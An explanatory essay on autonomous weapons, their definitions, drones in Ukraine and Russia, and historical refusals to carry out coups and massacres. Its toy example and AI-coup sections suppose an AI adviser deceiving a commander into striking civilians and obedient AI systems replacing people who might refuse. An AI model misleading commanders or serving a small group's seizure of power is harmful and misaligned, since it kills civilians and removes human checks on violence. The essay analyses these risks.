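# Autonomous weapons and the number of people needed to cause mass harm

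## What is an autonomous weapon, and how do we count the people it needs?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Some are old and fairly simple. Since the 1970s, warships have carried radar-guided guns that track and shoot at incoming missiles on their own, because no sailor could react in time. The newer ones are mostly small drones, and the war in Ukraine has sped up their development. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members negotiate by consensus.

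Most of that discussion is about the laws of war, including whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who answers for its mistakes. Another concern is how many people it takes to kill on a large scale. It has usually taken many people to give orders, fight, supply and build, and any of them could refuse, delay or report what was happening. A weapon that does part of their work might let a small group do what once took an army. An AI system with harmful aims might also have fewer people to persuade or deceive. The size of either effect depends on what the weapons do by themselves and which people we count.

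### Who selects the target

Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, classifies weapons mainly by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon both selects and attacks its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, though it may steer itself to them. The usual example is the "fire and forget" missile, which homes in on an aircraft that the pilot picked.

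Military writers also classify weapons by the human's place in the "loop". With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop attacks that would otherwise proceed. With a human out of the loop, nobody steps in after activation. These categories don't exactly match the directive's. A ship's gun with a sailor at the off switch has a human on the loop, yet it counts as autonomous under the directive because it would fire if the sailor did nothing.

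The US military has automated several tasks other than selecting targets. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists finding and tracking possible targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking targets already selected, timing the shot, and homing in on the target (CNAS 2021). A weapon can do nearly all of these tasks and remain semi-autonomous, as long as a person selects the targets.

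Three definitions of an autonomous weapon dominate the debate. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares the American definition with later ones. Under the US directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets with no further intervention by a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses almost the same verbs in its definition. Its position paper (ICRC, 2026) adds the concern that the weapon's surroundings trigger the strike, through sensors and a generalised target profile, so the user cannot determine in advance whom the weapon will hit.

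The third wording comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body working on the subject since 2017. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates preparing the CCW's Seventh Review Conference that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes weapons and components that together "can identify, select, and engage a target with force" without action by the person operating them.

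These definitions look alike and give the same answer for most weapons, but they differ on mines. The US directive excludes mines by name, whereas the ICRC's wording, taken literally, includes landmines. The experts also argued over whether the force had to be lethal. One draft said "lethal force", and Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon that took off a civilian's limb would then fall outside the definition. The final version says only "force". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) broadly welcomed the draft characterisation as workable and urged states not to narrow it.

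### A drone that locks on

Terminal guidance, which is now common, makes it hard to say whether a weapon is autonomous. It is software that steers a drone or missile through the last part of its flight, often after the radio link is lost. A pilot flies the drone by camera, finds a truck, marks it on the screen and presses a button, and the drone then steers itself into the truck. One Ukrainian interceptor uses terminal guidance against other aircraft from up to two kilometres away, and its pilot can still control the thrust or detonate it during the approach.

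On those facts alone, none of the three wordings covers the drone. The operator selected the truck, so the directive classes the drone as semi-autonomous. The experts' text excludes attacks in which the people who plan, decide on or carry them out determine the specific target or group of targets. The ICRC's concern doesn't apply because the user knows exactly what the drone will hit.

A small change to a weapon can make it autonomous under one definition but not another. No authority has ruled on the variants below, so we classify them by the plain wording of each definition.

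Suppose first that the pilot marks a convoy and the software picks the vehicle. The directive still classes this as semi-autonomous, because it allows for "specific target groups". The experts' text probably also excludes it from the definition of an autonomous weapon. In the United Nations transcript of 4 September, in den Bosch said for the record that a specific group means something like a particular formation that the personnel identified, whereas a system that chooses for itself within a category of targets still meets the definition. Several delegates noted in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript from the same session, that the ICRC had wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Bangladesh's delegate explained that, with this word order, a person would have determined each target in the group. By that standard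 the convoy drone is autonomous.

Now suppose the pilot marks the truck, but the drone lies dormant and attacks much later. Ireland's delegate called the exclusion a loophole because the operator's assessment of a target becomes more outdated the longer the weapon operates. In den Bosch responded by adding "and the moment of engagement" to the draft, so that people would have to decide the time of the attack as well as the target. The American definition has no such timing requirement, although a separate testing rule in the directive requires weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended.

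The drone may instead lose the truck behind some trees, search again, and select a similar one. It then hits the second truck because that truck matches a stored pattern, not because the pilot chose it. This is very close to the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon.

Two parts of the experts' text fit together awkwardly. In den Bosch insisted that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, but the exclusion depends on what people did in a particular attack. A drone that can find its own targets but is sent to attack a truck its pilot marked is therefore hard to classify. Disagreements like this have slowed progress toward a treaty. They matter less for counting people, because one pilot launches one drone however it is used or classified.

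### Recognition software and general AI models

The software in most of these weapons has a narrow task. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, describes a basic model in which a machine analyses sensor inputs over a period of time, and the system applies force at a time and place based on that analysis. A target profile is the set of conditions the inputs must match for the system to apply force.

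Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes two real examples in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area and compares each radar signal it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. It dives on a match and breaks off if the radar goes quiet. Nobody needs to know beforehand where the radars are. SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, learns the features of certain target types before a strike and matches them against what its camera picks up. In both cases people have already decided that such objects are lawful targets, built the profile and fixed how close a match must be. The machine, not a person, then confirms that a particular radar or vehicle is one of them.

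Harpy does select its targets, but it does so by making a comparison. It cannot plan a campaign, invent a pretext or persuade a colonel to do anything. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, as the broadcaster Anews notes in an explainer.

By contrast, a general AI model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can hold a conversation, write orders and reports, draft plans and operate other software, but it has no warhead. Worries about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, are about these general systems and make little sense for a radar-matching program.

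A general model can be combined with narrow weapons in a couple of ways. It may work as a decision-support system, software that proposes targets or plans to a person who formally decides and then launches the weapons. Or engineers may connect the model to the weapons so that it can launch them itself. The definitions above are poorly suited to the first arrangement. Sari treats selection as what separates an autonomous weapon from a decision-support tool, and Australia's delegate said that the experts' text did not aim to cover decision-support systems that feed information to such weapons. The definitions therefore cover the weapon, which merely matches patterns, but not the model, which could mislead a commander. The combination is plausible, since the US military used Claude during its 2026 war on Iran, though Anthropic, which makes Claude, barred its use in fully autonomous weapons.

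### Four ways to count

People who say that a weapon "needs fewer humans" may mean any of four numbers:

- **Participants:** everyone who must do their part, knowingly or not, for the act to succeed. This is the cooperation requirement.
- **People to convince:** those who must actually believe in the act, or in a false account of it.
- **People who could stop it:** those whose refusal or intervention would halt the act, or some of it, in time.
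- **People who would notice:** those in a position to see that something is wrong.

A toy example with invented figures shows how differently they behave. A leader has authorised a commander to order strikes. The commander has ten operators, each flying one armed drone, plus three maintainers and two suppliers. An AI adviser convinces the commander that a building holds enemy fighters, when it is actually full of civilians. In the automated version, one operator launches ten drones, which fly to the area and pick out targets without sending back pictures.

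| | Ten operators, one drone each | One operator, ten autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 | 8 |
| People to convince | 1 | 1 |
| People who could stop it | 15 | 6 |
| People who would notice before the strike | 10 | 0 |

In either version, the AI has to fool only the commander. The operators, maintainers and suppliers don't need to be convinced about the building, as long as they accept an order that comes through the usual channel and looks lawful. A human liar whom the commander listened to could have done the same long before drones existed. Automation can't reduce the number of people who must be fooled by much, because it was already small.

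Automation does remove people who might have stopped the strike. The suppliers never could have, since their parts arrived months earlier. The fall from 15 people to 6 understates the change, because the leader and the maintainers could stop the strike but have no reason to. The leader hasn't heard about it, and the maintainers don't know where the drones are going. Only the ten operators watching their screens have both the power and a reason to stop it, and the automated version has nobody in that position.

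Suppose each of those ten operators has a 5% chance of objecting loudly enough for someone higher up to hear. If they act independently, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% for a single operator. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because they sit in the same unit, heard the same briefing and fear the same commander, so the true figure for ten lies somewhere between 5% and 40%. An operator who refuses also withholds only one drone in ten, so the attack continues unless the complaint reaches somebody who can call off the rest.

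The table leaves out some of the people behind the automated strike: those who wrote the recognition software, collected the profiles, set the matching threshold and tested the result. If we count them, the automated strike may have as many participants as the crewed one. But they did their work long before the strike, for a type of target, and knew nothing of this building. Because automation moves their work so far ahead of the act, they can neither notice nor stop it, so a high cooperation requirement is weaker protection than it sounds.

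An AI may also have to convince more than one person. Sari's Lieber Institute article describes NATO's targeting procedure, in which political guidance first limits what forces may attack. Staff then find and describe possible targets, test the intelligence, check that each target is lawful and rank the results, and the operator confirms the target's identity just before the strike. An AI has to mislead several groups if the people at each stage look at the evidence for themselves, but one falsehood can pass through every stage if they all read from the same decision-support screen. We should therefore count independent judgements rather than signatures.

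Design rules also affect these numbers. The US directive, as annotated by CNAS (2023), requires that operators get transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating it. A working off switch increases the number of people who could stop an attack. Status feedback does less to increase the number who would notice, because an operator can know that all ten drones are working normally without knowing what is in the building.

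## Why has mass violence needed many willing people?

The number of people who could stop an attack matters little unless some of them would actually do it. The case that some would starts with rulers' dependence on other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running, and each of those people could refuse. Forethought worries that loyal AI workers and robot soldiers would end this reliance. How much protection we would lose depends on how often ordinary participants have actually refused or obstructed mass violence.

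A ruler or plotter needs enough people, not everyone. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. In Ghana in 1966, about 500 soldiers brought a new government to power. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* counts around 530 coups since 1950, including failed attempts. In the 1970s there were about a dozen attempts a year, and roughly half succeeded.

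### Coups as a guessing game

Political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) offers an explanation of how a few hundred soldiers can defeat an army of many thousands in a coup. It draws on 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts, according to his Naval War College staff profile. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Earlier writers had treated a coup either as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a sort of election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

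He models this with a standard game called the battle of the sexes, in which two players want different outcomes but would both rather match than clash. In an example with invented numbers, two colonels command neighbouring barracks, and Colonel A prefers the government. A gets 2 if both stay loyal, 1 if both join the coup, and 0 if they split, because then their soldiers shoot at each other. If A thinks Colonel B will join with probability q, joining is worth q × 1 to A and staying loyal is worth (1 − q) × 2. So A joins whenever q is above 2/3, even though he prefers the government.

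The plotters therefore only have to push q past two thirds, not win A over to their cause. This is why they rush to the radio station, and why Singh thinks they should announce that they have already won instead of explaining their grievances. It also fits what Ghanaian officers told him. Most said their politics had little to do with which side they took, and that they picked the likely winner to protect themselves and their soldiers.

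Reviewers have found gaps in Singh's theory. Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objected that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and that his data start in 1950 and so miss the German and Japanese plots Orbach had studied. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and undecided officers were starting to lean their way until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. The officers' beliefs about the emperor decided the outcome. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels seized a major TV station, as recommended in Singh's theory, but lost after President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

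The statistics are also weaker than 471 cases might suggest. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, a review with the same title as the book, pointed out that they rest on two correlations: coups succeed more often when senior officers lead them and when earlier coups in the country succeeded. Generals may do better because people believe them, as Singh thinks, or because they command more troops. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, noted that by Singh's own account, the Ghanaian plotters of 1967 controlled the message but failed because loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

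Even a weaker version of the theory undermines the idea that needing many people is a safeguard against mass violence. An army of 50,000 contains 50,000 people who could refuse, but if each is watching the others, a single rumour can sway them all.

### Moscow and Seoul

An assault can fail because the people ordered to carry it out refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners led by the KGB chief and the defence minister put President Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the parliament building. A few days later he told Russian television that the KGB's elite Alpha Group had refused to storm it. The Los Angeles Times reported his account in *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*. He said that superiors had threatened about 20 commanders with court-martial and execution, first one at a time and then all together in a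 gym. None agreed, and the assault, planned for 6 p.m., was repeatedly postponed until dawn.

Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, also claimed to have refused an order to arrest Yeltsin. In his account, which The Moscow Times (2011) retold, the order came from a deputy defence minister, and all of Grachev's deputies refused with him, although they expected a military tribunal if the plotters won. Grachev said he then phoned the head of Alpha, who agreed to hold back too.

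Both men had reason to embellish these stories. Yeltsin was thanking his rescuers on television, and Grachev had attended the plotters' planning sessions. During the coup Grachev sent a battalion to parliament. The plotters heard that it had taken control of the building, while Yeltsin heard that it had come to protect him. Grachev seems to have been waiting to see who would win more than defying the plotters.

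Historians disagree about how much the refusals mattered. Svetlana Savranskaya argued in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later* (2011) that the army played a decisive role because key units disobeyed orders and sided with the democrats. Singh thinks the plotters had much stronger forces but lost because Yeltsin's camp spread false reports of mass defections. Yazov called the troops off on the last night after hearing how large the crowd outside parliament was. The plotters' expectation of refusal probably did more to stop the coup than actual refusals did, so refusal only had to seem plausible.

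South Korea came through a similar night in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A court later found that he had ordered the special forces commander to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out (The Dong-A Ilbo, *Court rejects Yoon’s martial law claim*, 2026). It also found that he had told another commander to press on even if parliament voted to end martial law, since he could declare it again. Yoon denied giving the order to drag people out and has appealed against his life sentence.

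The troops did not drag out enough South Korean lawmakers to stop the vote. Lawmakers pushed past armed soldiers and police and voted down the martial law decree, and the attempt collapsed within hours, according to WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. The troops left soon after the vote, but it would be generous to say their commanders refused. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five of them to between nine and 18 years in prison for sending the troops and organising teams to arrest politicians, as The Korea Times reported in *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

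In both capitals, the officers did most of what their leaders asked. They moved troops, surrounded buildings and attended the meetings, but they stalled when somebody had to use force on the people inside.

### General Xu's refusal

Xu Qinxian refused much earlier and more plainly than the officers in Moscow or Seoul, but it made little difference. He commanded China's 38th Group Army, an elite force based near Beijing. On 18 May 1989, while he was in hospital with kidney stones, his superiors summoned him and ordered him to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital by the 20th to enforce martial law against the student-led protests. We know what he did next in unusual detail because a recording of his closed trial appeared online in late 2025 and Human Rights in China published a transcript, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025).

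Xu told the judges he had argued that this was a political movement that needed a political solution. In combat the lines are clear, he said, but here good and bad people were mixed together, and whoever carried out the order might become a "sinner of history". He then passed the order on to his own army over a secure telephone. He thought the unit should obey, but he would not take part himself.

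Passing on the order mattered most. Joseph Torigian's *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (2026) describes how the leadership stripped Xu of his command that same night. His fellow officers changed his mind the next day, and he began issuing instructions, not knowing that he had already lost the job. His army set out without him. Crowds of Beijing residents blocked it on 20 May, which did more to stop it than Xu had, but only temporarily. Two weeks later the army forced its way into the centre and killed at least hundreds of people.

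Others shared Xu's doubts. Seven retired generals and two retired marshals appealed for a peaceful solution, and most of the party's top committee thought martial law was a terrible idea, as did the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang. Zhao refused to enforce the decision but accepted that it was legitimate. Hardly any of the senior people with doubts were willing to act first. Torigian's explanation is that these men had spent their lives in a party that ran on obedience to a core leader, and rejecting Deng Xiaoping would have meant rejecting the party.

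### The men who could step out

Fear of punishment explains some of this compliance, but punishment was not much of a threat in the case that Christopher Browning, an American historian, describes in *Ordinary Men* (1992). The book draws on postwar interrogations of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men, mostly middle-aged and from Hamburg. In July 1942 the battalion received orders to round up the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, keep the working-age men for labour, and shoot the women, children and elderly.

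The commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was visibly distressed by the order. Before the shooting started, he said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. About a dozen did. The others killed around 1,500 people that day. More men dropped out or kept out of sight once they had begun, and Browning estimated that between 10% and 20% of those assigned to shoot avoided it. They suffered no serious punishment. By the end of 1943, the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and forced some 45,000 more onto trains to the Treblinka death camp.

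Browning put most weight on conformity. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and looked like a coward or a snob. Those who did get out usually said they were too weak for it, which kept them on good terms with everyone and gave nobody else a reason to stop. Daniel Goldhagen, a political scientist who worked from many of the same records, argued in 1996 that the men killed willingly because they hated Jews. The dispute continues, but it matters less here because peer pressure and shared hatred both push a whole battalion toward killing. Trapp also never needed 500 killers, so he could excuse anyone who asked and still have more than enough.

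### How much protection do a hundred people give?

Simple arithmetic gives some support to the intuition that needing many participants protects against mass violence. If each person has the same 5% chance of objecting as the drone operators had earlier, and everyone decides independently, the chance that nobody among n people objects is 0.95ⁿ. That is 77% for five people and only 0.6% for a hundred. On these assumptions, a plot that needs a hundred participants is very unlikely to stay secret.

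But soldiers in one unit don't decide independently, and this matters more in larger units. Suppose that in half of all units, a trusted commander or a common hatred means nobody ever objects, while in the other half, each soldier independently has a 10% chance of objecting. The average soldier still has a 5% chance of objecting, as before, but the chance that nobody objects in a unit of a hundred is now ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. Adding soldiers cannot push it below 50%, because in half of all units nobody would object at any size.

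Copies of one AI model have the same training and the same flaws, so an argument that overcomes one copy's refusal will usually overcome the others'. If the copies behave identically, needing a hundred of them is no more of a safeguard than needing one. Forethought warns that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems.

| Number of people or copies | Nobody objects: independent people | Nobody objects: soldiers in the two kinds of unit | Nobody objects: identical AI copies |
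|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 80% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 50% | 95% |

Real copies aren't quite identical. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, and copies in different places receive different information, so one might refuse an order that another follows. This adds little safety, because whoever runs the system can ask again or start a fresh copy. Replacing a copy takes seconds, while the Chinese leadership needed an evening to replace General Xu.

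The table may understate how well machines could prevent massacres, because it gives the chance that nobody objects, and one objection may not be enough. At Józefów, a dozen men objected and the massacre went ahead. Suppose an act stops only if at least half the participants refuse. If a hundred people each have an independent 5% chance of refusing, we expect about five to refuse, and the chance that fifty do is practically zero. A hundred identical copies of a model have a 5% chance of all refusing together. So if developers could train a model to refuse massacres reliably, it would be a better barrier than the men of Battalion 101 were. But that barrier would depend on one training process and the few people who control it.

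### Which acts the check has stopped

Historically, the need for many willing people seems to have been the strongest check against a sudden seizure of power in a capital city. The victims are fellow citizens, sometimes famous ones, the whole country is watching, and the officers don't know who will be giving orders next week. Delay is often enough to defeat the plotters, because each missed deadline makes them look weaker. Still, about half the attempts of the 1970s succeeded, so the check is not reliable.

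Refusal has been a much weaker check on killing by an established government, especially when the state has already marked the victims as enemies. The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had no doubt that the same government would be in power the following week. Their commanders also had months to carry out the killings, so it made no difference if a few men dropped out on any given day. Beijing in 1989 was an intermediate case. Residents stopped an army on 20 May, but Deng's hold on the party was secure enough that he could wait and try again.

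Sometimes the number of people involved hardly matters, because the outcome depends on one of them. The famous example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be a false alarm in 1983.

Suppliers, planners and staff officers seldom refused anything in these cases, so replacing them with software would remove little of the protection that refusals provide. The refusals and hesitations that mattered in Moscow and Seoul came from armed people standing in front of a building, and autonomous weapons would do their job. An AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI systems for work that once needed many supporters, would therefore gain more from a few thousand obedient machines at parliament than from automating the rest of the army.

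## Which automated weapons are in use, and what human work have they replaced?

No army yet has machines that could replace the soldiers outside those parliaments. The automated weapons in service in late 2026 mostly attack other machines, such as missiles, radars, vehicles and drones, and the robots that work among soldiers mostly carry supplies. But the war in Ukraine is quickly changing which parts of an attack still require a person.

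Somebody or something has to find a target, choose it, approve the strike, steer the weapon and fire it. Automating one of these tasks may not reduce the number of people needed, because that depends on how long each weapon occupies a person. Engineers who study robot control call the number of machines one person can run the fan-out. It is roughly the length of the mission divided by the time each machine needs the person's attention. An operator who must steer for all of a ten-minute flight can run one drone. If each drone needs only 30 seconds of attention, the same operator could in principle run 20. The real number would be lower, since several drones may need help at the same time.

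### Ships, borders and radars

The oldest automated weapons defend ships. Phalanx, a gun on many American and allied warships, uses radar to detect incoming missiles and software to determine from their speed and course whether they are threats. It then fires and corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets. Sailors decide when to put it in automatic mode and can switch it off. A four-barrelled anti-aircraft gun in the Second World War needed about ten people to load, aim and fire it. Phalanx needs fewer, although a warship still carries hundreds of people.

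Patriot, the American air-defence system, also has an automatic mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to accept that classification.

Sentry guns watch for intruders in place of border guards. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* describes autonomous sentry guns along South Korea's side of the border with the North. "Autonomous" is probably too strong a word, because the maker of the best-known model said in 2010 that it could detect intruders by itself but not fire by itself, which leaves a person in a control room to choose targets and approve firing. With these guns, a few people can watch a stretch of border that would otherwise need many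 sentries.

Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, operates almost entirely on its own after launch. People choose the area, the time and the library of radar signals, and no pilot flies it. A single truck can carry 18 Harpys. Radars are unusually easy targets for a machine to identify, because few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air-defence radar. Identifying trucks by camera is harder, and most of the new weapons in Ukraine use cameras.

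### One pilot, one drone

Militaries use terminal guidance, which lets a drone steer itself through the last stretch of flight, mainly because of jamming. Russia and Ukraine block radio signals so heavily along the front that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to the Hindustan Times article *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A drone with terminal guidance can still hit its target if it loses its radio link near the end of its flight.

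NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test flight outside Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company. The pilot flew the drone with a control stick and found an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software, which was trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects, takes over for about the last 500 metres. In this test it replaced only the pilot's steering on the final approach, and a person still found the car, chose it and approved the attack.

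Drones that lock on to a target and fly the last stretch themselves save very little labour per drone. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes trials run with Brave1, the state body that supports defence start-ups. Each drone flew two kilometres and had to lock on from at least 500 metres away. A pilot who hands over control at 500 metres has already flown three quarters of the way. At a steady speed, one pilot could handle an average of 2,000 ÷ 1,500, or about 1.3, drones at once, which in practice means one pilot per drone.

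The Fourth Law claims that its module raises hit rates two to five times, which would reduce the labour needed per hit. If one flight in five used to hit, a pilot needed five flights per target on average, and doubling the hit rate would cut that to two and a half. The company sells the module, so its figure may be inflated.

The ministry's trials are better evidence, though the test was not very demanding. The target was a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, the pilot had to take both hands off the controls, and a team passed if it hit the target in at least two of three attempts. Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry recommended buying from all six. But a drone that hits 70% of the time would pass such a test 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so if all seven drones were that accurate, we should expect five or six to pass. The ministry also did not mention any jamming,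 decoys or civilian cars. The trials tested whether the software could follow a vehicle, but they are little evidence of whether it could pick the right one.

The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of 2026, but it gave no starting number. Defense Daily and other outlets repeated the claim with the ministry as their only source. The closest thing to a baseline comes from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. She found that about 10,000 of the almost 2 million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024, or 0.5%, were AI-enabled, as the Financial Times reported in *Ukraine's 'drone war' hastens development of autonomous weapons*.

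Drone purchases in 2024 give only a rough sense of the scale of AI-guided strikes in 2026. If AI-guided strikes were 0.5% of the total in January and the total didn't change, a tenfold rise would take them to 5%. If they started at 3%, which is plausible after another year of sales, they would now be at 30%. In either case, a pilot would still be steering most drones all the way.

The ministry says that a human decides whether to strike. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), a report on the same trials, adds that the military will decide for each mission whether to switch on automatic guidance.

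### Interceptors that need one click

Interceptor drones destroy Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Ukraine is large and the newer Shaheds have jet engines, so interceptors have to be ready everywhere with as few operators as possible. As recently as 2025, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told reporters that interceptors still relied on a pilot watching through the drone's camera (The Kyiv Independent, *AI drones in Ukraine*).

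A newer interceptor drone from the Ukrainian company MaXon Systems has passed combat trials in the Kharkiv region. The operator selects a target with one click and the drone flies to it, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov explained in Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator*. Near the target, the drone's software recognises the Shahed and guides the drone in. The operator can cancel at any moment, which United24 Media called a "human-in-the-loop" safeguard. That term usually describes a step like the operator's click, while the ability to cancel is usually called "human-on-the-loop".

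According to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*, the ministry says the system automates 95% of the interception, from launch to destruction. It is unclear whether the 95% refers to steps, minutes or something else, but this kind of automation could change the number of people needed. If an interception takes ten minutes and needs one minute of attention, one person could handle ten at once, a fan-out of ten. Shaheds tend to arrive in waves, which would lower that number. A mistaken lock also matters less here than on the ground, because Shaheds have nobody on board and little else in the night sky has their shape and speed.

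### Robots that carry water and wounded soldiers

The largest numbers come from ground robots, which are small tracked or wheeled vehicles. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that they completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Cheap attack drones have made it too dangerous to drive ordinary vehicles near the front, so brigades now use robots to deliver supplies and evacuate the wounded. A few also lay or clear mines, scout, launch drones or attack.

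The vast majority of the missions are simple supply runs. The Ministry of Defence's *Robots at work* (2026) counted about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions between January and early September, more than 25,000 of them in August. The data come from the military's battle-management software, and units earn points for each successful mission that they can spend on equipment, so they have a reason to log everything. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* noted that the number of units reporting missions had risen from 117 to 230 in five months. Some of the fourfold rise must come from new units starting to report, but the monthly totals are too large for that to be the main explanation.

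Ground drones have mostly taken over the work of drivers, porters and stretcher-bearers. The Lowy Institute cites a colonel who said that they handle 70% of his brigade's frontline logistics. One unit used a single robot for 18 trips in a month, which took 88.5 hours in total, or almost five hours each. A person usually drives such a robot by remote control, so one operator may spend most of a working day on a single delivery. The robot keeps that person out of the line of fire, but it doesn't obviously reduce the number of people the army needs.

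Ukrainian commanders hope ground robots will eventually replace infantry. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, an enthusiast for the robots, has forecast that units using them could cut their frontline infantry by up to 30% by the end of 2026 and perhaps by 80% later. An armed robot reportedly held one position for about 45 days, which is the closest a robot has come to doing an infantry soldier's job. But Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots to Ukraine's forces, said in July 2026 that only "a very small number" were in combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in "small numbers" in combat roles*). A remotely controlled machine gun on tracks also still has an operator who can refuse to fire, although that person is in less danger than a soldier at the front and sees only what the camera shows.

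At sea, uncrewed boats have replaced far more people per weapon. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* credits Ukraine's sea drones, which are about the size of a jet ski, with sinking or damaging at least 19 Russian warships. A navy would once have needed ships with dozens or hundreds of sailors each to do that.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Russia has given software a larger role. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone, which Kramer (2026) compared to a model airplane, flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. Operators had launched them toward a petrol station 14 km from the front line. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Investigators found small Nvidia consumer computers in the wreckage of two drones and could read the code listing what the drones should attack. The software was most likely looking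 for propane tanks. The Molniya missed, struck the wall of an apartment building and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

Bondar told the New York Times, which investigated the strike, that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. In 2025, Bondar had said that nobody was yet operating drones fully autonomously in Ukraine.

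Whether the strike fits the definitions depends on what counts as the target. The Insider reported that operators sent the drone toward a specific petrol station and that it selected a target by itself in the final stretch. If the target was the station, people chose it and the software only picked the point to aim at, but if the target was the propane tanks, the software found and chose them, which makes the drone autonomous under the American definition. The Hindustan Times took the second view. For counting the people needed, the lack of a radio link matters more than whether the drones were autonomous, because once the six drones were in the air, nobody could see what they were about to hit or call them off.

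A drone that searches for its own target also makes more mistakes than one that follows a marked target. Suppose, for illustration, that the software always recognises a real propane tank but also mistakes 1% of harmless objects for one. If the drone flies over 1,000 harmless objects and one real tank, the software will make about ten false matches. If the drone dives at the first match, it hits the real tank only about 10% of the time. When a pilot marks the tank on a screen, the drone doesn't have to tell it apart from the other 1,000 objects.

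In December 2026, Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, said that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and AI-equipped Gerans, the Russian versions of the Shahed, against Kyiv. He said that target recognition still made many errors (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) summarises his remarks). OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ* gives a fuller account, in which he adds that the system often produces false positives and that nobody should ever use it without a human. He also said that some of the drones are fully autonomous, while others combine remote and automatic control.

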